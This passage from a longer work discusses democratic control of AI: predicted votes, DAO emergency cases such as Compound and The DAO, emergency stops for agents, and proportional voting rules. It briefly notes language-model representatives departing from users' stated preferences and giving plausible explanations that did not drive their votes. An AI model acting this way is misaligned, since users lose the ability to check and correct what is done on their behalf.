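Partial copying also limits how accurate the majority can be. If the eleven voters all copy one another in half of the cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is right about 81% of the time. Adding more voters can raise that to at most 85%, because the majority is still right only 70% of the time in the cases where they copy one another.

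In virtual democracy, a predicted vote is correct if it matches the person's real preference. For example, if 1,000 people choose between A and B and the models predict 900 of their choices correctly, the models are 90% accurate.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 550 | 450 |
| 100 errors spread evenly | 540 | 460 |
| 100 errors, all among A's supporters | 450 | 550 |

Individual accuracy is 90% in both of the last two rows, but the shared error changes the winner. Besides measuring individual accuracy, developers should therefore compare predicted totals with real votes on a sample of questions, separately for different groups.

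Language models make shared errors likely. In the simplest design for AI representatives, one model votes for everybody, and only the description of the person changes. If that model misreads a proposal, it can do so for everyone. The model's own opinion can also sway many votes at once. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, an average of 59% of the invented voters supported more immigration into the United States when the model acted as a delegate, but 92% did when it acted as a long-term trustee. A fund or government that saw only the final tally could mistake one model's opinion for a near-consensus.

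Changing the voting rule can help if the voters make different mistakes, but no rule can correct a mistake they all make. Zhao, Wang and Peng tested different rules in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) by having language-model agents vote on answers to test questions. Most of the 52 multi-agent systems they surveyed let one agent decide or used plurality voting. Their own system, GEDI, offers a range of rules based on rankings. Some of these rules improved some models' results, in certain cases with only three agents. The agents were trying to find correct answers and didn't represent anyone, so the results provide little evidence about fairness.

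### Inspecting and overruling a predicted vote

People should at least know that a model is voting on their behalf. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that, according to Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, the project was originally meant only to describe how people judge dilemmas. The proposal to use the answers in automated decisions came later, so people who answered 13 dilemmas on the website hadn't obviously agreed to help decide whom a car should kill.

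The food charity's participants had much more control. Lee and colleagues showed them graphs of how their models weighted each feature, and every test case where the two models disagreed with each other or with the participant. One participant chose a handwritten rule that was right 76% of the time over a fitted model that was right 90% of the time, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

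His choice also suggests that people's answers depend on how the question is asked, which is a difficulty for the whole method. A staff member at the charity favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared particular recipients. She eventually chose the fitted model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. A volunteer realised while writing a rule that she had been inconsistent about the size of organisations, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Both were partly making up their minds as they built their models, so a model fitted to their first answers would have misrepresented them.

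Fulay and colleagues suggest sending fund shareholders real-time notices of each vote and the reasons for it. Shareholders could then correct misunderstandings, add information and update their views before particular meetings. The written reasons may be unreliable, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that had no effect on its vote. A shareholder could test a reason by changing the part of their profile it refers to and checking whether the vote changes.

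A right to overrule the model also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when someone doesn't respond. A fund could send its investors the predicted votes two weeks before a meeting, mark those with probabilities close to 50%, and replace any prediction with a real vote if the investor casts one. Many people would never look at the predictions, so if a fund enrolled everyone automatically and treated silence as approval, most votes might come from models that nobody had checked. The fund could instead let each person's model expire after a year unless they confirmed it, though that would bring back some of the low turnout that the models were meant to fix.

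A trustee's mistakes are harder to correct than a delegate's. If a delegate votes against a person's wishes, that person can point out the mistake, but a trustee's developer can reply that the person would agree after more thought, which is almost impossible to disprove. Fulay and colleagues argue that users should know when a system is departing from their stated preferences, and should be able to switch it back to a delegate or cast the vote themselves.

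None of this works in advance for an agent that acts every few seconds. People can only review a sample of its past decisions and correct the models that predict their votes. The developer could then rerun the earlier votes with the corrected models to find out how many decisions would have changed and which of those can still be reversed.

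## Slow votes and fast systems

A vote by people takes days, compared with seconds for a predicted vote, and an AI agent can keep working while they decide. An agent that takes one consequential action a second takes 604,800 of them during a seven-day vote. If a fault spoils one action in 10,000, about 60 will go wrong before the vote ends. Even a one-hour vote would leave time for 3,600 actions, and only people who were free that hour could take part.

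Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Their members vote on changes to live software that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep in sync. Members usually get one vote per token (a tradable digital asset) and can often delegate their votes. The software may hold a lot of money, so faults are expensive, and public records show when the faults happened. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) estimate that technical exploits between 2016 and 2026 caused about $10 billion in losses that emergency action might have limited.

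### Four delays before a fix

To fix a fault by vote, someone has to notice it, voters have to learn about it, they have to vote, and someone has to carry out the result. Compound is a lending service whose token holders vote on its software. Its documentation lists fixed times for the last three steps: two days for review, three for voting, and two more before a change takes effect. To pass, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. The table compares Compound's delays with those after a 2016 attack on an investment fund called The DAO.

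| Delay | Compound, 2021 | The DAO, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | Up to three and a half hours | Less than a day |
| Informing voters | Two days of review | Four weeks of debate |
| Voting | Three days | About a day |
| Carrying out the result | Two days | About four days |

In both cases, voting took less than half the total time. If Compound cut its voting period from three days to one, a fix would still take five days.

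With AI, the first and last delays could be much longer. Missing money is easy to notice, but a subtle fault in an agent's behaviour may not be. Suppose reviewers check 200 random actions a day from the agent that acts every second. If a fault affects one action in 10,000, they would see it about once every 50 days, and it would happen about 430 times in that period. Once people have voted for a fix, a developer can change an agent's written instructions in minutes, but retraining a model and testing the result can take weeks.

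### Compound's nine days

On 29 September 2021, Proposal 62 took effect at Compound, a lending service whose users earn its voting token, COMP, by lending and borrowing. The proposal let voters set separate rewards for lenders and borrowers. It had passed by 729,781 votes to 0, but the new code had a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

Rekt's *Overcompensated* dates the first faulty claims to about 22:20 UTC. Within three and a half hours, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that users could already have claimed about 168,000 tokens, worth around $50 million.

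Nobody had the power to stop the payments. Compound has a Pause Guardian, a group of four to six people who can switch off four functions in an emergency, but claiming rewards isn't one of them. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) later gave Compound five out of five for decentralisation in a crisis because key stakeholders had so few special powers. That may be a fair score for decentralisation, but the lack of such powers is also why the payments continued.

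Within hours, a member submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off rewards until someone found a proper fix. The proposal had to go through the same process as any other change, while more tokens kept entering the pool that users could claim from. On Sunday 3 October, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, reported that another 202,472.5 tokens had entered the pool. Bloomberg News' *DeFi Platform's Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* counted these tokens as accidentally distributed, though users never claimed some of them.

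Proposal 63 won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken outside services that claimed rewards automatically. According to Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47*, some opponents thought keeping those services running mattered more than the tokens still at risk. A narrower fix, Proposal 64, passed by 1,037,107 votes to 0 and took effect on 8 October.

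Six days later, the organisation's newsletter, Compound Digest, reported in *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) that users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 tokens and returned 163,000 of them. The unreturned 200,000 were worth about $63 million at the price on 4 October. Another 130,000 had stayed in the pool.

On these figures, almost half of the wrongly claimed tokens were already gone by the time of that first news report, and no realistic vote could have saved them. A pause at that point could have saved most of the other 195,000.

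Compound's delays were meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*. But a delay only helps if someone uses it to find the problem, and the people who reviewed Proposal 62 missed the bug. Boardroom reports that a later upgrade to Compound's price data also failed, which helped persuade members to consider adding a new process for proposals.

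### The DAO's 27 days

The DAO also had a built-in delay, which in this case protected investors. The fund ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and members could leave by moving their share into a new "child" fund. On 17 June 2016, an attacker found that the software paid out before it updated the member's balance, so the same share could be withdrawn many times. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $60 million, while the technical blog Hacking Distributed (2016) put it at around $53 million. The estimates probably differ because the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, was changing quickly.

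However, nobody could empty a new child fund straight away. Buterin (2016), a co-founder of Ethereum, told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* on the day of the attack that the attacker would have to wait about 27 days to withdraw the money. He described a proposed software change that would freeze the money and leave "plenty of time for discussion". Meanwhile, volunteers used the same bug to move the rest of the fund, originally worth around $100 million, into their own child fund.

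People needed the time to reach a consensus. A week after the attack on The DAO, the Ethereum developer Péter Szilágyi remarked in *DAO Wars* (2016) on the "surprising amount of debate" this took.

The proposed freeze also had a serious flaw. It relied on miners, whose computers process Ethereum's transactions for a fee, to reject any transaction that touched the stolen money. On 28 June, two days before the freeze was due to start, Hacking Distributed pointed out that someone could flood the network with transactions that required heavy computation and touched the money only at the end. Miners would have to do all the computation before rejecting each one, and they would collect no fee. If the attacker had been able to withdraw the money within a day, the community might well have adopted the freeze before anyone found this flaw.

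The eventual remedy was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that moved the money into an account where investors could reclaim it. On 15 July, the developer Jeffrey Wilcke announced in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that a vote weighted by ether holdings would decide whether Geth, one of the main Ethereum programs, supported the fork by default. The count took place about a day later. Users could still override the default.

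The fork on 20 July moved about 12 million ether, including the money the volunteers had rescued. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners were using the new version. A minority kept the unaltered record, which became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

By then, 33 days had passed, so the 27-day wait was over. The stolen money was still there because, as Hacking Distributed had explained, the attacker could only start the withdrawal process after the wait ended.

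The delay at The DAO held up the harmful action, which was moving the stolen money, whereas at Compound payments went out immediately and the delay held up the fix. Designers of a similar system for AI should therefore consider which actions a delay will hold up, as well as how long it should last.

### Five ways to act before a vote

Several arrangements let a system act, or let someone stop it, without a new vote each time. They differ in who decides at the moment of action and in what people can undo later.

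| Arrangement | Who decides at the moment | What people can undo | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules voted in advance | Software or a model that applies the rule | The rule, for future cases | Nobody foresaw the case, or the model misreads the rule |
| Officers with later review | The officers | Their appointment, and any reversible decisions | Officers abuse their power, or the review comes too late |
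| Veto window | Officers, unless voters object in time | The whole decision, until the window closes | Voters don't notice it |
| Predicted votes | Models of the voters | Future predictions, and any reversible decisions | The models make the same mistake |
| Emergency stop | A small group | The stop, but not the harm before it | The group acts too late, wrongly or not at all |

**Rules voted in advance** can work at any speed. The written principles that AI models already follow are one example. Some blockchain rules are stricter because software can check them exactly. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, in which a service lists conditions that must never occur, and the network simulates every transaction and drops any that would cause one. The Linea network adopted this system in January 2026.

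Elem and Talmon credit the system with zero false positives, which is true only in the sense that it blocks nothing the rules allow. The rules themselves can be wrong. A cap on daily rewards would have contained Compound's bug, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. An AI agent could have a similar cap on how much it spends or how many emails it sends. Such a check is much harder to write for a rule like "do not mislead people".

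**Officers whose decisions are reviewed later** can deal with cases that nobody foresaw. One way to limit their power is to let them make only temporary decisions. In May 2025, thieves stole from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. Elem and Talmon classify the response as a freeze by a delegated body, followed by a vote on recovering the money. The freeze held $162 million in place while voters decided who would get it. The vote had the support of 90.9% of the stake, the currency people had committed to running the network.

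Those who later review the use of emergency powers have to be willing to end them. Elem and Talmon compare emergency powers on blockchains with those of governments, and cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. Some legal provisions depend on it, so legislators have a reason to keep renewing it. An expiry date on an AI company's emergency powers could become a formality in the same way.

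**Veto windows** let officers act unless enough voters object. A proposal to Compound's members, listed on Goverland, would use one for routine financial settings on three networks. Three of five council members would have to approve a change. Token holders would then have three days to block it, and if they didn't, it would take effect a day later. Blocking it would take 400,000 votes, the same number an ordinary proposal needs to pass, so low turnout would let a change through instead of stopping it.

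That process would take at least four days, or seven if 200,000 votes against triggered an extension. It would require much less of voters' attention but would not be much faster. It could still suit an AI agent's rarest and most serious actions. If one action in 100,000 had to wait for possible objections, the agent that acts every second would produce about six notices a week. If one in 1,000 had to wait, it would produce about 605, and most people would stop reading them.

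Predicted votes are fast enough, but an accurate model of voters also reproduces their oversights. No one voted against Compound's Proposal 62, which contained a bug, so accurately predicted votes would have passed the same bug sooner.

Bachmann and colleagues mention SCRUF-D, a related system that recommends items to users. Software agents that represent different ideas of fairness each rank the possible recommendations, and a voting rule combines their rankings with the system's own. Experts currently choose the agents, but Bachmann and colleagues suggest that each could represent a group of stakeholders instead. The vote would run at machine speed, but the stakeholders would take part only through their agents.

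Emergency stops work best when the people who control them act quickly and the stops cover the right things. Compound's Pause Guardian has deliberately narrow powers, which in 2021 were too narrow to help. It can never prevent users from withdrawing their deposits or repaying their loans, so it can't trap anyone's money.

Elem and Talmon found that, across 705 incidents, stops aimed at single accounts or features contained the damage at least as well as broader ones and were slightly faster at the median. This may partly be because people use narrow stops on simpler problems, but the finding still supports giving an AI agent separate switches, such as one for email and another for payments. Shutting down the whole agent could itself cause harm if the agent had deleted old files and not yet saved the new ones.

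Tally Newsletter suggests a sixth possibility, a fast-track vote with shorter delays and a higher threshold. Proposal 63 got over a million votes, so it would have passed even with double the threshold, provided people had voted in time. But a short vote is easier to win by surprise, for instance with borrowed voting power.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

Whoever holds an emergency stop has to decide before knowing whether the alarm is real. Suppose the alarm has a probability p of being right, the fault would cost h per hour, a vote would take T hours, and a mistaken stop would cost w in total. Stopping at once is cheaper on average if

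p × h × T > (1 − p) × w

Slow votes strengthen the case for letting somebody act alone. Suppose a faulty agent would cost its users $1,000 an hour, and stopping it by mistake would cost $20,000. Waiting a week for a vote would cost $168,000 if the fault is real, so stopping the agent immediately is worthwhile if the alarm is more than about 11% likely to be right. If people could vote within six hours, waiting would cost only $6,000, and the alarm would have to be more than about 77% likely to be right.

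But a mistaken stop may also last until the vote. Compound's guardian can't restart what it has paused, so a false alarm could switch off a function for at least a week. If a mistaken stop costs $500 for every hour it lasts, the condition becomes

p × 1,000 × T > (1 − p) × 500 × T

The length of the vote, T, cancels out, so stopping is worthwhile if p is above one third. A slow vote still increases the loss from either mistake. Letting the guardian lift its own pause would reduce the loss from false alarms, but it would also let the guardian end a justified pause early.

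These sums leave out the drawbacks of simply having the power to freeze money. Elem and Talmon count these separately, because a group with that power may abuse it or lose control of it to an attacker, and some users will trust the system less even if nobody ever uses the power. They cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks, in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes.

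However, a few disasters account for much of the damage. On the curve that Elem and Talmon fit to past losses, an incident ten times as costly is only about 21 times as rare. A typical year is therefore a poor guide to the value of an emergency stop, which could go unused for a decade and then prevent enough damage in one afternoon to recoup its cost. The case for stopping is even stronger when the harm is permanent and the stop is temporary, although no formula can settle how much weight to give a death or a loss of privacy.

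### Where the comparison with AI ends

Compound's problem was that nobody could intervene. By contrast, staff at a company that runs its own AI model can usually change or withdraw it whenever they like, but the public has no power to make them do so or to stop them. Models that anyone can download are closer to Compound's case, since no group can switch off every copy.

Mistakes by AI systems are also harder to reverse. The DAO's investors could get their money back because the money existed as entries in a single record, and most of the people who kept that record agreed to change it. No such change can recall a private file that an agent has emailed to a stranger, or give back the months someone spent without a benefit they were entitled to.

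The speed of DAO votes may also be misleading, because so few people have to take part. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) found that the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes in the median DAO, and the ten largest controlled about 98%. The largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the minimum turnout in about two thirds of the DAOs where they could measure this. They caution that this doesn't prove anyone has taken control. But ten well-informed delegates can reach a decision much faster than a representative sample of a thousand people, most of whom would have to learn about the subject first.

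Finally, Compound's software stayed mostly the same while its members voted, whereas AI developers often replace their models within months. The result of a public vote on one model's behaviour might arrive only after its successor has come out with abilities that voters weren't asked about. This happened after Anthropic's 2023 exercise, when later models became able to report illegal activity. Rules voted in advance therefore need regular new votes, and it is better to hold them when a release gives a model new abilities than on fixed dates.

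A standing panel of citizens, already briefed and paid to be available, could shorten the time needed to inform voters. It might confirm or lift an emergency stop within a day. An agent that acts every second would take 86,400 actions in that day, so the panel would still depend on someone else to pause the agent first.

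## Sharing influence across many decisions

An AI system may make thousands of decisions for the same people, and a voting rule that seems fair for each decision can leave the same people losing every time. Suppose 60% of a food charity's voters want donations to go to nearby pantries, while 40% want them to go to poorer areas further away. If the two groups disagree about ten donations, majority voting sends all ten to nearby pantries. If each group's influence were proportional to its size, about six would go to nearby pantries and four to poorer areas.

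Drawing a random ballot for each donation would give that result on average, but the larger group would win eight or more about one time in six. Tracking who has won so far makes the split more reliable.

### More weight for people who have lost

Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, proposed voting rules that take earlier results into account. For each decision, voters approve any options they would accept, and the option whose supporters have the most weight in total wins. One of these rules, Perpetual PAV, gives each voter a weight of

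1 / (1 + number of past decisions that went the voter's way)

Losing leaves a voter's weight unchanged while the winners' weights fall. With 60 voters for nearby pantries and 40 for poorer areas, the first four decisions go like this:

| Decision | Total weight for nearby | Total weight for poorer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 | Nearby |
| 2 | 60 × 1/2 = 30 | 40 × 1 = 40 | Poorer |
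| 3 | 60 × 1/2 = 30 | 40 × 1/2 = 20 | Nearby |
| 4 | 60 × 1/3 = 20 | 40 × 1/2 = 20 | Tie |

However ties are broken, the larger group wins three of the first five decisions and six of the first ten. The weights belong to individuals, so the rule still works when people change sides or the options change.

Lackner compared eight rules on three axioms:

- Simple proportionality: if everyone always approves the same single option, each option wins in proportion to its number of supporters.
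- Independence of unanimous decisions: adding a decision on which everyone agrees does not change the other results.
- Bounded dry spells: there is a limit to how many decisions in a row can go against any voter.

Perpetual PAV satisfies only the first. Its failure on the second would matter for an AI agent, because most of what an agent does is uncontroversial. After 100 unanimous decisions, everyone's weight is 1/101, and one more win barely changes it. The larger group would win the next 51 contested decisions before the smaller group won any.

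A rule called Perpetual Consensus satisfies all three axioms. After each decision, the voters on the winning side lose a combined weight equal to the total number of voters, split equally among them, and then every voter gains 1. If the decision was unanimous, each voter loses 1 and gains 1, so the weights don't change. The rule ignores voters whose weight has fallen to zero or below until it is positive again. With 1,000 voters, the proven limit on a losing streak is about 250,000 decisions. That is about three days for an agent making one decision a second, but more than 4,000 years for a committee making one a week.

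Simpler rules have worse problems. Lackner and Maly (2021) proved in *Perpetual Voting* that a rule based only on how often each voter has won, or only on how often each has lost, can't limit losing streaks. Rules that count only losses also fail simple proportionality.

### The method of equal shares

Another approach gives every voter the same budget to spend across the whole series of decisions. In the method of equal shares, each voter starts with 1 unit, and each decision costs the number of voters divided by the number of decisions, so with 100 voters and ten decisions, each costs 10 units. The supporters of the winning option split the price equally, but anyone who can't afford a full share pays whatever they have left. The rule chooses the option whose supporters can cover the price with the smallest maximum payment per person.

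Sending a donation to a nearby pantry uses 1/6 of a unit from the budget of each of the 60 people who support that choice, while sending it to a poorer area uses 1/4 of a unit from each of the 40 who support that one. The first six donations therefore go to nearby pantries, which uses up the larger group's budget, and the last four go to poorer areas.

The final split is the same as with Perpetual PAV, but the smaller group has to wait. If the charity replaced the software after six decisions, that group would have won none of them, whereas under Perpetual PAV it would have won two. The method also requires knowing the number of decisions in advance, which an AI developer rarely does.

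Sequential Phragmén, a rule based on an 1894 proposal for electing Sweden's parliament, avoids that requirement. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the winning option's supporters share. The rule picks the option that minimizes the highest total load among the supporters who share it, so people who have won less often tend to get their way. In the example, it produces the same first four results as Perpetual PAV.

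### Guarantees with and without foresight

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026) examine what such rules can guarantee to groups. A group agrees on a decision if all its members approve some option in common. If a group of size s, out of n voters, agrees on k decisions, its fair share is

k × s / n, rounded down

If a group makes up a quarter of the voters and its members agree on 12 decisions, it should get at least three of them. Two axioms define "get" differently. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that, in at least three decisions, some member of the group approves the winner, and it can be a different member each time. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that the same member approves the winner in at least three decisions. Each axiom has a weak version that covers only groups that agree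 on every decision.

The axioms apply to every possible group, so nobody has to draw up a list of groups first, as max-min training requires.

| Rule | What it must know in advance | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of equal shares | The number of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) | All votes on all decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

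Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) chooses the outcomes of a whole series of decisions at once. Each voter's first win adds 1 to the score, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and PAV picks the series with the highest total. Perpetual PAV decides one case at a time, and it can fail even weak proportional justified representation (PJR). No rule can guarantee extended justified representation (EJR) without seeing future votes.

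Without information about later preferences, a rule can also leave some voters worse off than necessary without benefiting anyone else. In one example, seven voters make seven decisions. Five of them always want b. The other two agree on a for the first two decisions, but afterwards each wants something different. Sequential Phragmén and equal shares both choose b five times, then give each of the other two voters one win. Choosing a twice and then b five times would have given those two voters two wins each, and the other five would still have had five. But at the start, neither rule has the information that the two voters will stop agreeing.

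These axioms also count undisputed decisions toward a group's fair share. If 50 out of 100 decisions are unanimous, a 40% minority wins those 50, which is already more than its fair share of 40. The majority could then win all 50 contested decisions without violating any of the axioms. A developer could apply the rule only to contested decisions, but somebody would have to decide which decisions count as contested.

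### Tests on simulated and real votes

Chandak and colleagues simulated 20 voters making 50 decisions, each with 20 options. About a third of the voters had views clustered around one point and the rest around another. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in how often voters got their way, with 0 meaning perfect equality.

| Rule | Decisions the average voter approved | Decisions approved by a voter a quarter of the way up from the bottom | Gini coefficient |
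|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals wins each time | 49% | 1% | 0.41 |
| PAV | 44% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 42% | 22% | 0.21 |
| Method of equal shares | 40% | 21% | 0.22 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 38% | 21% | 0.19 |
| Voters take turns to choose | 31% | 16% | 0.21 |

The average voter did 5 percentage points worse under PAV, but people who had been losing almost every time no longer did. Sequential Phragmén did nearly as well without using future votes.

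The researchers also applied the rules to ballots from US general elections in California and Colorado, treating each office or ballot measure as one decision. PAV spread success more evenly than the method those elections used, and average approval hardly fell. Voters might not accept the results, though. A candidate for sheriff could lose despite having the most votes, because that candidate's supporters had already won the contest for treasurer.

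The most relevant test for AI used the country models trained on Moral Machine answers. The researchers had all 197 models vote on 100 decisions, choosing options on which the countries disagreed. They also trained a single model on an equal number of answers from each country. It made the same choice as simple approval voting in 84% of cases, and its results were about as unequal as those of approval voting. The proportional rules distributed success much more evenly. The single model mostly sided with the most popular view, so balanced training data did not give each country a proportional share of the decisions.

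### Newer work on fairness over time

*Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) showed that every series of approval votes has an outcome that satisfies two axioms stronger than EJR. Both imply EJR, so a rule would still need to see future votes to guarantee either.

*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) calculates how much such guarantees can reduce total approval. In the food example, ten wins for the larger group produce 600 approvals, while a six-to-four split produces 520, or 13% fewer. The loss is much larger in the worst cases. For the weakest axiom, which guarantees a large enough group just one win, the loss almost disappears when there are far more decisions than voters. For PJR and EJR, it can grow with the square root of the number of voters, even if the number of decisions grows in proportion.

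Rankings make proportionality harder, because they don't show which options a voter would accept. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives an example from preference training. Half of the annotators always prefer the most concise answer, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Choosing the most popular answer to every prompt would train the model only on concise answers. A proportional rule would choose three concise answers, two detailed and one cautious for every six prompts.

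Hazon and colleagues avoid guessing how far down a ranking a voter's approval extends by requiring a fair result wherever the cutoff is placed. They proved that no rule can always achieve even weak EJR under this requirement. If the cutoff can vary between decisions but is the same for all voters, a rule given only the number of decisions can still guarantee weak PJR.

Partial turnout also causes difficulty, because a rule has to treat a missed vote as a win, a loss or neither. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes having artificial delegates vote for people who are absent. The delegates' votes would have the same weaknesses as other predicted votes.

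### Pretending to lose

A rule that compensates voters for losing gives them a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose all 100 food charity voters want the first donation to go to a school, and they split 60 to 40 on the second. If everyone votes honestly under Perpetual PAV, all their weights fall to 1/2 and the larger group wins the second decision by 30 to 20. If the 40 falsely oppose the school, it still wins, but they keep their full weight and win the second decision by 40 to 30.

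Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding. They prove that in two broad families of rules, which include PAV, the only rule immune to it is the one that maximises total approval and ignores who has won before. Free-riding can backfire, because an early change in weights can alter several later results.

Lackner and colleagues simulated 20 voters making 20 decisions. Among the cases where free-riding changed how often the voter won, it backfired in an average of 3.7% under the one-at-a-time version of PAV, and in 17.2% under a rule that always favours the least satisfied voters. They call the risk considerable, but 3.7% seems unlikely to deter anyone. A greater danger is that many people free-ride at once. If all 100 voters pretended to oppose the school, it would lose even though everyone wanted it.

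### Decisions that are unequal or linked

All these rules count each win equally. A minority could win four decisions about the wording of emails and lose six about who gets food. Developers could weight decisions by importance, but people also disagree about how important each decision is. Storable votes, an older method that Lackner discusses, let people save votes for the decisions they care about most, but minorities then have to use their votes strategically to get a fair share.

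The rules also treat each decision as independent of the others. Suppose an AI agent files an office's documents, and 60% of the staff want them sorted by date while 40% want them sorted by client. Either system would work for everyone, but sorting 60% of the documents by date and the rest by client would make them hard for everyone to find.

Peters, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine test, suggests using proportional rules to mix the outputs of several language models. The models could vote on each fragment of text as a separate decision. They can adjust their votes to the text so far, which helps keep it grammatical. But a paragraph with three sentences in favor of moving money from the police and two against may not express anybody's view.

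### Which AI behaviour can be divided

Proportional sharing works best when a system makes many similar decisions, each outcome is acceptable by itself, and the same people experience the whole series. Decisions that can meet these conditions include which pantry gets a donation, which local event an app features each day, which style of answer goes into a training set, and what mix of sources a system consults.

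Sharing influence across decisions fails for safety rules. If a chatbot refuses six out of ten requests for help with a weapon, a user can ask again. It also fails for privacy, because one leak is enough to reveal a secret. A chatbot also should not give a false answer 10% of the time because 10% of voters believe it. Lackner warns that the case for including every minority may not hold for high-stakes political decisions, particularly when some voters hold extreme and harmful views.

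Decisions about individuals are also hard to divide. The self-driving car in the Moral Machine test could choose whom to hit partly based on which countries had lost earlier votes. Two pedestrians in identical situations would then be treated differently for a reason unrelated to either of them. The same objection applies to loans and welfare benefits. It is weaker when people have equal claims to something and there isn't enough for everyone, since people often accept taking turns or drawing lots.

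Where consistency matters, groups can sometimes share influence by each deciding some of the policies, instead of splitting influence over every policy. A coalition government does this when each party gets its way on some parts of the programme. Voters could settle ten separate questions about an AI system's behaviour, with the smaller group winning about four, and the system would apply each answer consistently. Both answers to each question would still have to be acceptable, and the smaller group would need a way to show which questions it cared about most.

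## Strategic voting, fake voters and captured votes

Free-riding is one of several ways to get more out of a vote than an honest ballot would give. Some methods need only one dishonest voter, while others need money, fake accounts or control of the voting platform.

### Exaggerating a preference

Suppose five annotators compare answers with and without safety warnings. A developer fits a weight to each annotator's choices and trains a model on the average weight. A positive weight means the annotator likes warnings. The first annotator mildly dislikes them, and can answer honestly or exaggerate.

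| First annotator | Weights of all five | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerating | −4, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The exaggeration makes the mean negative, so the model learns to leave out warnings even though four of the five annotators like them. Exaggerating is easy because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator who rejects the answer with a warning 98% of the time instead of 73% gets a weight of −4 instead of −1.

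The median doesn't move. As with the middle voter's favourite point, the first annotator could shift it only in the direction they don't want.

Annotators can also gain by lying about things they don't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, the first of whom cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer X has 0.5 units of each, while answer Y has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, X wins with a total benefit of 1 to Y's 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, X's apparent total falls to 0.5 and Y wins. The first annotator's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

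Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, one such liar can wipe out nearly all the benefit from a method designed to maximise the average. Max-min training is open to manipulation too. However, a strategyproof method, under which no annotator can ever gain by lying, cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit with k annotators, or 1% with 100. This limit follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between the same two outputs every time.

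They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit weights to each annotator's comparisons separately, with a margin of error around them.
2. Take the median of each weight across annotators, allowing for every value within those margins.
3. Train the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons each annotator makes halves the limit on what anyone can gain by lying. The loss of quality also shrinks towards zero as the number of annotators and the number of comparisons each makes increase.

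These guarantees assume that a developer can adjust every feature of an answer independently, but more detailed answers are usually longer. They also assume that the median annotator is close to the average one. If 51 people have a weight of 0.1 on warnings and 49 have a weight of −5, the median is 0.1 but the mean is −2.4. Using the median limits the effect of exaggerated preferences, but it also limits the effect of preferences that really are strong.

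### Making honesty pay

Other researchers propose using payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals that extend Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, a method from auction theory in which people pay for the losses their reports cause others.

Suppose a unit of benefit in the example with X and Y is worth $100. If the first annotator is honest, X wins. They get $50 of benefit and pay nothing, because X would have won without them. If they lie, Y wins and they get $75 of benefit. But the second annotator loses $50 of benefit because of the lie, so the first has to pay $50 and is left with $25, half of what they would have gotten by being honest.

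Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. Annotators expect to receive money, not pay it, and a public vote run this way would favour people who can afford to pay more. Another scheme gradually gives more weight to the annotators who prove most accurate. That makes sense for questions of fact, but there is no obvious way to score accuracy when people disagree about values.

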